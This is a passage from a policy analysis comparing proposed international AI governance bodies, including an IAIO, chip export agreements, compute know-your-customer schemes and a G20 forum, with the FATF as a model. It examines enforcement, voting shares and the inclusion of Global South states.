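Another part of Article XXI deals with goods for military use. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* finds that it contains a "purpose test" that guards against abuse, but warns that the standard of proof is a problem for items with both civilian and military uses. The IAIO would have particular trouble with this exception because its regime covers only civilian AI, so its members would be banning civilian products on the ground that they supplied an army.

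*The Validity of Trade Restrictions on Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2024) takes the opposite side and defends the US limits on exports of chips and other AI technology to China as a legitimate use of the security exception.

A ruling on those limits would come closest to settling the question for the IAIO. China challenged them at the WTO in December 2022, complaining in part that they force other countries to follow US policy. The case has not reached a panel. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls it "a surprisingly close call" whether the limits break Articles I and XI and whether Article XXI would excuse them. Nobody has litigated similar questions in the GATT's roughly eighty years. Jaffe expects that either decision would probably push the US, China or both further from the WTO.

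Unlike the US controls, the IAIO's bans would apply a common standard to every state rather than single out a rival. This advantage helps most under Article XX, which looks like the better defence for import bans. Even so, Trager and colleagues are more confident than the later legal work justifies. IAIO members could agree not to sue one another, but the states with a grievance would be non-members.

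### Later designs that withhold chips

Some later proposals focus on chips and avoid most of the trouble with supply chains. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether countries follow them. To back this up, states in a "Secure Chips Agreement" would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

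Belfield models his proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. He mentions the FATF only when he compares his agency with the IAIO, noting that the FATF, ICAO and IMO have no non-proliferation regime behind them, whereas the IAEA does. But the IAIO proposal adds its own export controls, so the two designs are closer than his comparison suggests.

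The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Governments give each advanced chip a unique ID and record transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that if a chip goes missing its last recorded holder is responsible. Inspectors carry out random audits.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips. One of these would check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal.
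4. Members withhold advanced chips from states outside the agency's regime.

Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, which makes this chain of custody far more practical than one for code. Many steps in the chip supply chain also have only one to three companies, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

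Belfield accepts that withholding chips would encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and rival chip industries. He replies that existing US controls already create those incentives, that smuggling has been fairly limited, and that rival industries are years or decades away. Countries might also resent being denied what others are allowed, as many do under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as likely objectors. He recognizes that China could see the agreement as hostile, but argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the current controls do not.

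In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop all developers, even those in states that follow the rules, from using more than a set amount of compute to train a model. An international council would decide which chips to control and sort buyers into classes. National agencies would license exports and limit how many chips each buyer could have.

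They name the FATF once, alongside the WTO, as an example of policy coordination through registries, certification and harmonized national rules. They examine four precedents in detail: the nuclear weapons regime, the chemical weapons regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports, and Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. They borrow "know your customer" checks from banking, so that cloud companies would have to verify who was renting large amounts of compute. The FATF requires banks to make similar checks, but the design doesn't use the FATF's reviews of states or its public lists.

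| Design | What outsiders or rule-breakers lose | Role of the FATF |
|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | Sales of AI products; possibly also chips, models and other inputs | One of three main models |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Large quantities of the most advanced chips | Named only in a comparison with the IAIO |
| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | New chips, and permission to keep using some existing ones | Named once in passing |

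*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also starts with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, aimed mainly at states outside the agreement. Member states would accept limits on their own frontier research too, so the controls would be meant to stop outsiders from going ahead with that research without them.

An ordinary export ban leaves a state with the chips it has already bought. Belfield thinks this stockpile would soon become uncompetitive because new generations of chips arrive so quickly. His third phase could also include chips that slow down or stop unless their certificates are regularly renewed. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which a chip needs a new licence after using a fixed allowance of computation. The authority could refuse to renew the licence if the chip had moved to a prohibited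 country. They expect a version delivered through software updates could be ready within a year, but warn that well-resourced groups might tamper with it or forge licences.

All of these controls depend on frontier training still needing huge numbers of advanced chips in one place. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training changed that. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind in which developers trained models across separate groups of chips, with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them, and got comparable performance.

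## What would peer review without trade bans look like?

Other proposals use the FATF's standards and reviews but leave out the trade bans. Under these, a state that falls short of the standards can usually still buy chips and sell AI products, so the pressure to improve has to come from something other than trade restrictions.

### A forum under the G20

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* is a short memo by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank that works on technology and national security. The memo is undated, but its sources suggest it appeared in 2023 or soon after.

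FAIRR would have three aims related to generative AI. It would try to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing the technology, and to reduce the most serious harms to society, such as discrimination by biased systems. It would also give governments a place to settle disputes when one state uses AI against another, for instance in influence campaigns or surveillance. SCSP wanted a single body for all of this because governments sometimes act through non-state groups online, which makes state and non-state misuse hard to separate.

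SCSP ruled out a treaty, citing the difficulty of ratification and widespread distrust of international institutions. FAIRR would instead agree on "soft law", non-binding standards that national regulators could write into their own rules. The memo does not draft any of these standards. It places the forum under the G20, on the model of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks in the world financial system. States outside the G20 could be founding members if they were home to a developer above a certain compute threshold, and such developers would also have votes. SCSP wanted China to take part, partly to make the rules consistent and partly to keep it from rallying other countries around rival ones.

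Members would review one another's domestic regulators, as members of the FSB and the FATF do. A poor review would mark a country as a higher risk, and SCSP expected companies to withdraw or investors to hold back as a result. The memo describes this in two sentences and gives no rating scale, timetable or follow-up procedure. As precedent for the penalty, an endnote cites a 2021 article by Purvaja Modak on how FATF grey-listing affected foreign investment in Pakistan.

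The Pakistani case does not apply easily to AI. Banks respond to a grey-listing partly because some governments' rules make it more expensive to deal with the listed country. No comparable rule makes investors look into how a government regulates AI. A fund buying Pakistani bonds would face no extra paperwork after a poor FAIRR review, and a fund buying shares in a Pakistani AI company might prefer a regulator that demanded little. A serious accident could change that preference, but investors would then react more to the accident than to the review.

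A review of regulators would also suit some of FAIRR's aims better than others. It could show whether a country investigates AI-assisted fraud or discriminatory lending software. But influence campaigns are often run by intelligence services, which an AI regulator would not normally supervise, so a government could get a good review and still run such campaigns.

In 2026, peer reviewers would have had little to examine in some countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that the United States was still deciding what kind of frontier AI regulator to have. The industry and the administration looked likely to settle on something like FINRA, the industry-run body that supervises US brokers.

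*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes similar gaps elsewhere. Canada has promised to expand its safety institute, the European Commission will fund an evaluation capacity by 2027, and Singapore has proposed a baseline set of safety tests. None of these measures imposes duties on model providers, although the EU's AI Act does. Early FAIRR reviews would therefore mostly be advice on what to build.

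### Growing out of the G7

Var Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, proposed building on the existing Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 launched the process in May 2023 and published its Principles and Code of Conduct for organizations using advanced AI that October. Shankar's article for the non-profit Responsible AI Institute is undated, but he wrote it after October 2023 and probably before January 2025, because he calls a US executive order on AI revoked that month a landmark.

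The FATF also began in the G7. It now has 40 members, including China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, and it took on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It still reviews its founders, including Canada, whose new evaluation it adopted in June 2026. Shankar hoped that the Hiroshima process could spread in the same way. He valued that it focused on the most advanced systems and moved faster than most multilateral efforts, but saw China's absence as a weakness.

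The Hiroshima standards would need more work before anyone could use them to review states, because they set out what AI developers should do, whereas the FATF's Recommendations are addressed to governments. Under the fourth Principle, for example, developers should share information and report incidents. An assessor could not pass or fail a government on that Principle until the G7 had agreed what governments must do about it, such as requiring incident reports by law.

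Shankar's model for putting the standards into practice was the financial intelligence unit, a national agency that collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks, analyses them and passes leads to investigators. The FATF encouraged countries to set up these units along similar lines, and Shankar credits their cooperation with giving its Recommendations "teeth". He thought AI safety institutes in the United States, Canada, Japan and the UK, together with the European AI Office, could do the same for AI.

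However, financial intelligence units get their information because the law requires banks to report. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the British institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers, and nobody knows how it would check compliance if a developer stopped cooperating. Financial intelligence units also don't review governments. The FATF's assessors do that, and Shankar's article doesn't assign anyone to do it for AI.

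The institutes might still review one another in a modest way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of options for a treaty, says that under an international agreement they would probably have to recognize each other's test results. A Canadian institute could accept a Japanese test result only if it trusted the method, so it would have a reason to examine that method. Companies would also benefit, because they could avoid repeating the same tests in every market.

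Shankar also wanted regional organizations to adapt global standards to local conditions, because the risks from advanced AI in Southeast Asia may differ from those in the United States or the Middle East. The FATF already works with such bodies, as it did in South Africa's evaluation.

Since then, the Hiroshima process has added voluntary reporting by companies. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened a framework in which developers can publicly report how they apply the Code of Conduct. Outsiders can use the reports to compare companies' accounts of themselves, but the reports are not a mutual evaluation because they do not rate the governments that regulate those companies.

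Shankar doubted that the FATF's lists would transfer easily to AI safety, which has no obvious equivalent to the loss of foreign money that can follow a listing. He suggested that governments might limit access to advanced AI systems, or to the cloud services that run them, in countries where they judged the use of such systems to be risky. The G7 would first need much closer agreement on matters such as AI policy and data protection. Limiting access would bring back a trade penalty like the IAIO's, but the penalty would depend on how people in the country used AI, so a country with no developers could lose access.

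### Checks on cloud customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States extend banks' "know your customer" duty to companies that rent out large amounts of compute. One purpose was to close a gap in US export controls, since Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them through the cloud. Renting also gives a government more control than selling does, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government cannot call back an exported chip.

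The full checks would apply only to customers above a compute threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at first near the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they can work out how much compute a customer has used without looking at its code or data. The checks would run roughly as follows:

1. The provider adds up each customer's compute and sets warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold.
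2. Before the customer reaches the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and compares the details with government registers.
3. The customer explains in general terms what it wants the compute for. The provider then watches for use that does not fit, such as signs of training by a customer that said it would only run finished models.
4. The provider keeps records and reports any customer that matches a high-risk profile defined by the government. If a customer reaches the threshold without completing the checks, the provider ends its access.

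Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a customer rents 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The customer would trigger the first warning after about 14 days and the second after 23, and would reach the threshold after 29. The provider would have around two weeks from the first warning to finish its checks. In practice it would probably know sooner, because customers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team.

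Egan and Heim suggest that the high-risk profile could include companies from countries on the FATF's black list. That would use a FATF list directly in AI policy, although countries are on it because of their controls on illicit finance, not anything to do with AI.

A developer could try to avoid the checks by dividing its training among several cloud providers. Bank customers similarly split their money into smaller amounts when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000. Cloud providers could compare records to catch this, but US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

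Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that a well-placed threshold would make it difficult to split a training run between providers to avoid checks. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were slightly above the compute used for current models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to hide a next-generation run. The argument is weaker for a developer that wants to go only a little over the threshold. Such a developer could split a run of 1.2 times the threshold between two providers. Each would see the customer pass the 50% warning, but neither would have to complete the checks unless they shared information.

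Heim and colleagues also propose that providers protect models from theft, verify some of what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. Providers can probably tell training from other work by how a customer uses the hardware. Ansari's paper reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Providers cannot yet confirm finer details, such as whether a developer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the developer's code or data.

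These checks apply to companies, and only the last part of the scheme concerns states. Egan and Heim wanted an intergovernmental organization like the FATF to share information about risks and align national standards. Without one, customers might avoid strict US checks by switching to providers in other countries. Heim and colleagues added that such a body could help align enforcement. Neither paper describes how states would review one another or suggests a public list of those that fall short.

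Privacy would be one of the harder issues for that body to settle. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and a duty to report European customers to Washington could cause a similar dispute. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would then share some information with the United States.

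The United States adopted part of the idea. An October 2023 executive order, which Shankar called a landmark, required cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. The order has since been revoked and now serves mainly as a precedent. Ansari rates customer checks as feasible in the near term, because a single provider could run them with little difficulty. Coordinating several providers would be harder.

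### Developers with their own chips

Customer checks work in banking because the bank and the customer are separate parties. A developer that trains models in its own data centre has no cloud provider to check it. Ansari concludes that access controls run by cloud providers cannot cover privately owned hardware at all.

This is a serious gap, because many leading developers own large data centres or have close ties to a company that does. In 2024, Google built data centres for its own products, OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had one with Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that in such cases both sides gain from fast progress and have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting".

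Egan and Heim thought the scheme could extend to companies' own hardware, but that the US government would probably need new legal authority. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to internal use, so that a company could not escape them by not naming itself as a customer. They also suggest outside scrutiny, a scheme for whistleblowers, spot checks, a register of advanced chips and possibly licences for compute providers.

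Those measures could work, but they would have the government inspect the developer more or less directly. Customer checks were attractive because a separate company, which already had the records, would do much of the work. The checks are therefore most useful for newcomers and foreign customers that rent their compute. An international review that rated states only on their cloud checks could give a high mark to a country whose largest developer trained on its own chips without outside scrutiny.

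### Monitoring how people use models

Egan and Heim set aside the compute needed to run finished models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the hardware paper, covers it. Models can now gain abilities after training, for instance by reasoning for longer or working as agents with tools, so rules that apply only to training miss part of the risk.

Ansari compares the monitoring of AI use with three existing systems: financial monitoring under the FATF, reporting on the side effects of medicines, and aviation safety reporting. Financial monitoring is the closest in structure, because it relies on regulated companies to monitor huge numbers of individual transactions. Ansari draws three lessons from it. Identity checks can work on a large scale if it is clear which companies must do them. Regulators should be able to adjust reporting thresholds over time, so the thresholds shouldn't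 be fixed in legislation. And states need to coordinate, because otherwise people will move their activity to places that don't monitor it.

The paper then rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI use. Companies already sell or operate the basic technology for 15 of them, although much of it falls short of what a regulator would need. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. The paper rates identifying account holders as a central tool for a national regulator but only a supporting one for an international agreement. States acting together would do better to focus on tracking work that crosses borders and recognizing one another's test results.

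None of the 20 methods is adequate against a capable state that runs models itself. Ansari adopts the FATF's coordination but not its lists, so the monitoring would work best in countries that already want it.

### A body with country assessments

Norway and Finland proposed an international institution in September 2026. According to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), it could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI systems reached certain levels of capability. The initiative also calls for mandatory testing before release and independent audits of companies. Norway's prime minister compared the institution to the IAEA rather than the FATF.

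The following month, IPS Journal published *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion piece by a former OECD chief of staff who also represented the organization at the G20. She cites the founding of the FATF as evidence that governments can set up a new body quickly once they agree on the problem. For the reviews themselves, she prefers the model of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, under which a technical body prepares an assessment of each country.

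Members approve those assessments by "consensus minus one", so a country cannot block criticism of itself if everyone else agrees. The convention also accepts different legal methods if they produce comparable results. This flexibility could help with AI, since some governments may prefer licensing and others liability or mandatory audits.

The piece also identifies a practical problem for any peer review. AI has no equivalent of the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks and brings together officials with roughly the same job in each country. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies for how they behave in the market. One state might send an official from its science ministry, another a data-protection regulator and a third a diplomat, and perhaps none of them would have supervised an AI developer.

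### Would a poor review matter?

Peer review can help a government that wants to improve but does not know how. It can also give a national regulator an argument for more staff or stronger powers. It is less certain that peer review can move a reluctant government, and the history of bank reporting in the United States is not encouraging. Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. The banks were companies breaking a domestic law, and states may care more about their reputation, but even a legal duty to report had little effect on the banks without enforcement.

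Kelland, the invented country from the earlier examples, has foreign AI trade worth 10 units a year, and full compliance would cost it 3. If a poor review led foreign buyers to cancel 5% of that trade, Kelland would lose half a unit. It would make only the reforms that cost less than that, such as publishing figures on AI incidents. Full compliance would be worth the cost only if a poor review led buyers to cancel more than 30% of the trade.

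Weak rules could also attract business. Heim and colleagues warn that some governments may use light regulation of compute to attract investment, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes. If weak rules brought Kelland an extra unit of business a year, buyers would have to cancel more than 40% of its trade. A published review might help such a government by showing companies where the rules were weakest.

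Public ratings of states' AI policies already exist. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* grades countries on, among other things, whether they take part in joint evaluations, have signed international statements and have hosted an AI summit since 2024. A government that disliked its grade could improve on some of these measures fairly easily, for example by hosting a summit. It could also ignore the grade, since no bank or customer has to act on it.

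Financial supervisors may offer the most realistic way to give a poor rating consequences without a trade ban. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates already requires licensed financial institutions to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Supervisors could ask for closer checks on suppliers from states with poor AI ratings, as many do for customers from countries on the FATF's lists. None of the lighter designs includes such checks. They would put pressure only on states whose companies sell AI to banks, but those companies would have a commercial reason to want a better regulator at home.

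The table sets out what the main lighter designs would require and what failure would cost.

| Design | Standard | Who evaluates | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRR (SCSP) | Non-binding rules, still to be written | Member states review one another's regulators | Whatever investors and companies decide to withdraw |
| Expanded Hiroshima process (Shankar) | G7 Principles and Code of Conduct for developers | Safety institutes oversee advanced AI; nobody named to review states | None at first; possibly access to models or cloud services if the G7 agrees |
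| Customer checks (Egan and Heim; Heim and colleagues) | Checks on identity and use above a compute threshold | Cloud providers check customers; national regulators check providers | Customers lose compute and providers face penalties; states might lose access to chips under a stricter version |
| Monitoring of AI use (Ansari) | Identity checks and adjustable reporting thresholds | AI and cloud companies, under national regulators | Users may lose access; no penalty for states |
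| New institution with country assessments (IPS Journal) | Common standards that countries can meet by different legal methods | An independent technical body; members approve its reports | None specified |

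## Who would write the rules, and would other states accept them?

Most of the standards these designs depend on do not exist yet. Whoever writes them will decide which countries can easily meet them, and a government that had no part in writing them may see little reason to follow them. Trager and colleagues leave open how the IAIO would make decisions, although they want the leading AI states to have a larger say. SCSP gives FAIRR a definite voting rule.

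### Three legal forms for the IAIO

The IAIO could be a UN agency, as ICAO is. Broad oversight by governments would give it more legitimacy than a private body would have. But the interests of the UN Security Council's five permanent members diverge on AI, so Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the IAIO should be part of the UN. Money might also be short. Chesterman (2026), who had been the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect* that governments discussing AI at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future had no appetite for an ambitious new institution and "even less money".

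The IAIO could instead be an independent non-profit like the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which runs the internet's domain name system. Creating ICANN did not require a treaty, and it has done its job well, but governments that want more influence over it complain that it lacks legitimate oversight. Trager and colleagues also consider a public-private partnership like the vaccine alliance Gavi, whose governing body includes firms and charities as well as governments. They call the IAIO an independent non-profit in one summary of the design but leave the choice open elsewhere.

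A private body could probably update its standards faster, but it would be in a weak position to judge governments. ICANN, a private body, manages domain names and does not decide whether a state enforces its laws. A government that lost export markets because of a private board's vote would probably call the decision illegitimate. Trager and colleagues describe standard-setting and certification as the work of separate bodies, so a partnership could write the standards while an intergovernmental organization issued the certificates.

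### Seats for the leading AI states

Trager and colleagues want the IAIO's board to include technical experts, civil society, and states with and without frontier AI. They also suggest copying a rule from the IAEA, whose board reserves places for the ten countries that the outgoing board judges most advanced in atomic technology. The places can pass to other countries as technology spreads. Reserving places is unequal, but the most advanced states might not join without extra influence.

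It is not obvious which states would get the reserved seats, because two rankings for 2022 that Trager and colleagues reprint lead to different lists. Exactly ten countries produced at least one "significant" machine-learning system that year: the United States, the UK, China, Canada, Germany, France, India, Israel, Russia and Singapore. If the board ranked countries by private investment in AI instead, South Korea and Argentina would replace Russia and Singapore. Latin America would therefore have a reserved seat only under the investment measure, and Africa would have none under either. Five of the ten countries in the first ranking produced only one system each, so a seat could depend on a single release. If the outgoing board made the decision, as at the IAEA, its members could choose whichever measure kept them on the board.

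A small state can block a rule if decisions are made by consensus, but it may not be able to hold out for long against a trading partner it depends on. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome*, describe how the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, won consensus decision-making at the UN's trade and development conference so that every country would have an equal stake. Trager and colleagues think that in practice consensus tends to favour powerful states.

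Trager and colleagues suggest electing staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. That would bring in people from more countries, but it could encourage governments to treat the posts as theirs. U4 reports that David Lewis, formerly the FATF's top official, complained of constant pressure to give secretariat jobs to staff from member governments instead of to candidates who had won them in open competition.

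### How FAIRR would count votes

Under SCSP's rule, states would together hold two-thirds of the votes and companies one-third. Each state's share would depend on how many qualifying AI companies had their headquarters there, with a minimum of one vote per state. SCSP does not specify the compute threshold a company would have to meet to qualify.

Suppose FAIRR has 20 member states and 14 qualifying companies, of which eight are in the United States, five in China and one in the United Arab Emirates. The US government gets eight votes, China's gets five, and the other 18 governments get one each, for a total of 31. The US government's share of all votes is then 8/31 × 2/3, or about 17%. If each company's vote has equal weight, the eight US companies have another 8/14 × 1/3, or about 19%.

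| Member | Government's share | Companies' share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.2% | 19.0% | 36.3% |
| China | 10.8% | 11.9% | 22.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 2.2% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| The other 17 states together | 36.6% | None | 36.6% |

The US government and US companies would have almost as many votes as the 17 states with no qualifying company combined. Governments as a group would remain dominant over companies, as SCSP wanted, but each of those 17 governments would have about 2.2% of the votes, slightly less than a single company.

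The gap would widen as the US industry grew. If two more US companies crossed the threshold, the American share would rise to 41%, and the share of each of the 17 states would fall to 2.0%. A country's first qualifying company would add nothing to its government's one guaranteed vote, so the United Arab Emirates has no more state votes than a country with no qualifying company. The rule also counts companies regardless of size, so the US government would lose a vote if two of the eight US companies merged.

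SCSP does not explain how companies would divide their third of the votes, so equal voting among them is an assumption. It proposes that they share their part of FAIRR's costs according to market capitalization. If they divided their votes the same way, a few very large companies could control most of the corporate share. Governments would pay most of the budget, in proportion to their votes, so membership would at least be cheap for small states.

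Many small states would not be members. Kelland, for example, is outside the G20 and would have no vote if its only developer fell below the threshold. But SCSP hoped that FAIRR would cover enough of the world economy to make non-members follow its rules too.

In *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance*, Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman (2023) also wanted the G20 to lead, but their reason was that existing AI initiatives did not reflect conditions in the Global South (the poorer countries mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America). FAIRR would also use the G20, but would give most of the votes to two countries and their companies, at least in this example.

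### A small club or a universal body

Most countries have taken little part in international AI agreements so far. According to Chesterman, the UN found in 2024 that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none.

*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Adan's post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), favours wider participation but also gives good reasons to begin with a small group. A small group of similar governments can agree sooner. Only a few countries host the companies that build the most advanced AI, so an agreement among them could remove much of the risk. Other countries might adopt the rules later, as more than 130 did with a global minimum tax that began in the OECD and the G20.

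Trust is another reason, especially when a standard depends on secret information. If a company found an algorithm that cut training compute tenfold, the compute needed for a model could fall from 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 5 × 10²³, below the IAIO's example threshold of 10²⁴. The standard-setters would have to lower the threshold, but telling a large organization about the discovery could help rivals copy it. Trager and colleagues suggest briefing only a few trusted officials, as states do when they share intelligence with the IAEA. A state could also recommend a standard without giving the technical reason for it. Close allies might accept that more readily than a distant government, which would have to change its laws without being told why.

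The argument about speed is weaker than it looks. Trager and colleagues want states to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a global summit. They point out that 52 governments took about a month in 1944 to negotiate the convention that created ICAO, but they acknowledge that many negotiations take much longer.

The first objection to a club is that it would be unfair. People everywhere will live with the effects of advanced AI, and under the IAIO their governments could also lose trade for breaking rules they did not help to write. Adan adds the practical objection that the ability to build dangerous AI will spread. If just one country failed to stop someone from publishing an AI tool useful for designing biological weapons, the whole world could suffer. Such tools need comparatively little compute, so an agreement among the countries that make or buy most of the chips might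 not prevent this.

A club's early choices can also be hard to undo. Adan cites two failed agreements led by major economies, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, and argues that exclusion made other countries distrust them. Exclusion was probably only part of the reason they failed, since opponents in rich countries did much to defeat both. France left the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

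The minimum tax spread much further, but a country that adopts it can hope to collect more revenue, whereas an IAIO certificate would mostly protect trade the country already had. The tax is therefore a doubtful guide to whether outsiders would willingly adopt a club's rules for AI.

Trager and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with minimum standards for all states and stricter ones among allies. The minimum could cover matters that require no secrets, such as tests of whether a model gives instructions for terrorism. The combination would meet the fairness objection only if the trade bans enforced the shared minimum and not the allies' stricter rules.

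Everyone would still need a real part in writing the minimum standards. Trager and colleagues want a core group of experts and governments to manage the negotiations after the summit, with advice from all UN members and from groups such as unions and consumer organizations. AI summits have a poor record on this kind of consultation. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* describes limited civil society participation at Bletchley in 2023. The Paris summit had working groups, but their influence varied and access to the main event was restricted.

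### How the FATF included poorer states

The FATF concentrated on its own members until the late 1990s and then reached other countries through regional bodies, of which there are now nine. These bodies can attend the Plenary and join its working groups, but only FATF members take part in the consensus. Most members are high-income, and South Africa is the only African state that belongs. One researcher cited by U4 found that the regional bodies put a disproportionate share of their work into checking compliance and had less influence on the standards.

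U4 also cites a report by the UN's Office of the Special Adviser on Africa, which found that some countries had rushed laws through under threat of sanctions and then failed to carry them out because they lacked money, expertise or political will. A trade ban could produce the same result in AI, with governments passing licensing laws to get a certificate but doing little to enforce them.

U4 reports an argument that giving every country an equal vote could weaken the FATF's standards. The same might happen in AI if enough governments hoped to attract data centres with weak rules. It is hard to tell how much influence poorer states have in the FATF, because it holds many of its meetings in private.

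### Would help and access be enough?

Trager and colleagues propose several kinds of help for poorer states, including an IAIO service for monitoring firms. But if Kelland used it, international staff would examine Kelland's companies while the United States and China supervised their own. Some governments would see this as a repeat of the nuclear regime, which has different rules for powerful states. A state that relied on the service for years might also never train the specialists it needed to argue about the next version of the standards.

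Helping countries build a national regulator would deal with that problem better, but it takes longer. In a report by contributors from eight Global South countries, Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, called on richer countries to support AI safety institutes in the Global South. The group wanted a feasibility study within six months and plans for implementation within two years. On that schedule, the six months allowed for agreeing the IAIO's structure would end before most of the institutes could advise their governments on it.

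Abungu and colleagues at the ILINA Program, a research group based in Kenya, object to treating these countries mainly as recipients of help. They cite the IAIO proposal among studies that pay more attention to international institutions but do not explore how Global South countries could make those institutions succeed or fail. This is a little harsh, since Trager and colleagues do give such countries seats on the board, though they say little about what the countries might do with those seats.

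Abungu and colleagues argue that some of these countries could become places where people build dangerous AI. India had already deployed 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and developers in India and Singapore could further train open-weight models until the new versions rivalled the originals. The authors want such developers to assess the risks and report them to a government agency, with lighter requirements at first for those with few resources. They concede that most Global South countries have struggled to run agencies strong enough for this, but think India and Singapore could if those governments considered it important enough, citing how well both countries enforce their tax laws.

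The UN climate treaty includes a principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which takes account of differences in countries' resources and past emissions. An IAIO could use a similar principle to spare small states the full cost of certification. Lighter rules for all poor countries would be risky, because developers could move to a poor country with large data centres. Basing duties on what a country hosts would be safer. A state with no large data centre might only have to report chip imports, while one that hosted frontier training would have to meet the full standard whatever its income.

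Regional bodies could let small states share experts and speak as a group. U4 reports that Namibia's representative raised the problem of poaching in the FATF's body for eastern and southern Africa, and that the secretariat then studied how criminals launder the proceeds. To change the global standards, a regional body would need to vote at meetings as well as attend them. U4 describes a proposal to group the FATF's non-members into constituencies with direct representation, and an IAIO could adopt this from the start.

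Some groundwork exists in the African Union's continental AI strategy, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and a Commonwealth consortium on AI, all listed in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). These initiatives concern AI policy in general, so they are weak evidence of how the governments behind them would vote on an IAIO. In 2023 the BRICS group, then made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for an effective global framework on AI. China also announced a BRICS study group on AI. Adan warns that Western governments could lose influence to such groups if they leave other countries out.

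Commentators from these regions also tend to ask for a share in decisions as well as assistance. Modern Diplomacy's *How the Global South Can Help the World Govern AI* (2025) describes an Indonesian network set up because governance tools built on Northern assumptions did not fit local conditions, and argues that both sides should "co-own" the results. According to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue*, the Tech Global Institute told the UN's dialogue on AI governance that Northern frameworks and priorities dominated the debate, and asked for more recognition of policies from regions including Latin America and Africa.

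Access to AI itself may be the hardest promise to keep. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO or a separate organization to share safe AI and spread its benefits, but they set no amount and name no source of funds. The promise also conflicts with their export controls, under which a certified state could still be refused chips. *Voice and Access in AI*, a 2024 GovAI paper by Trager, Adan and others, examines how fear of harmful uses leads the most advanced states to limit the access they offer.

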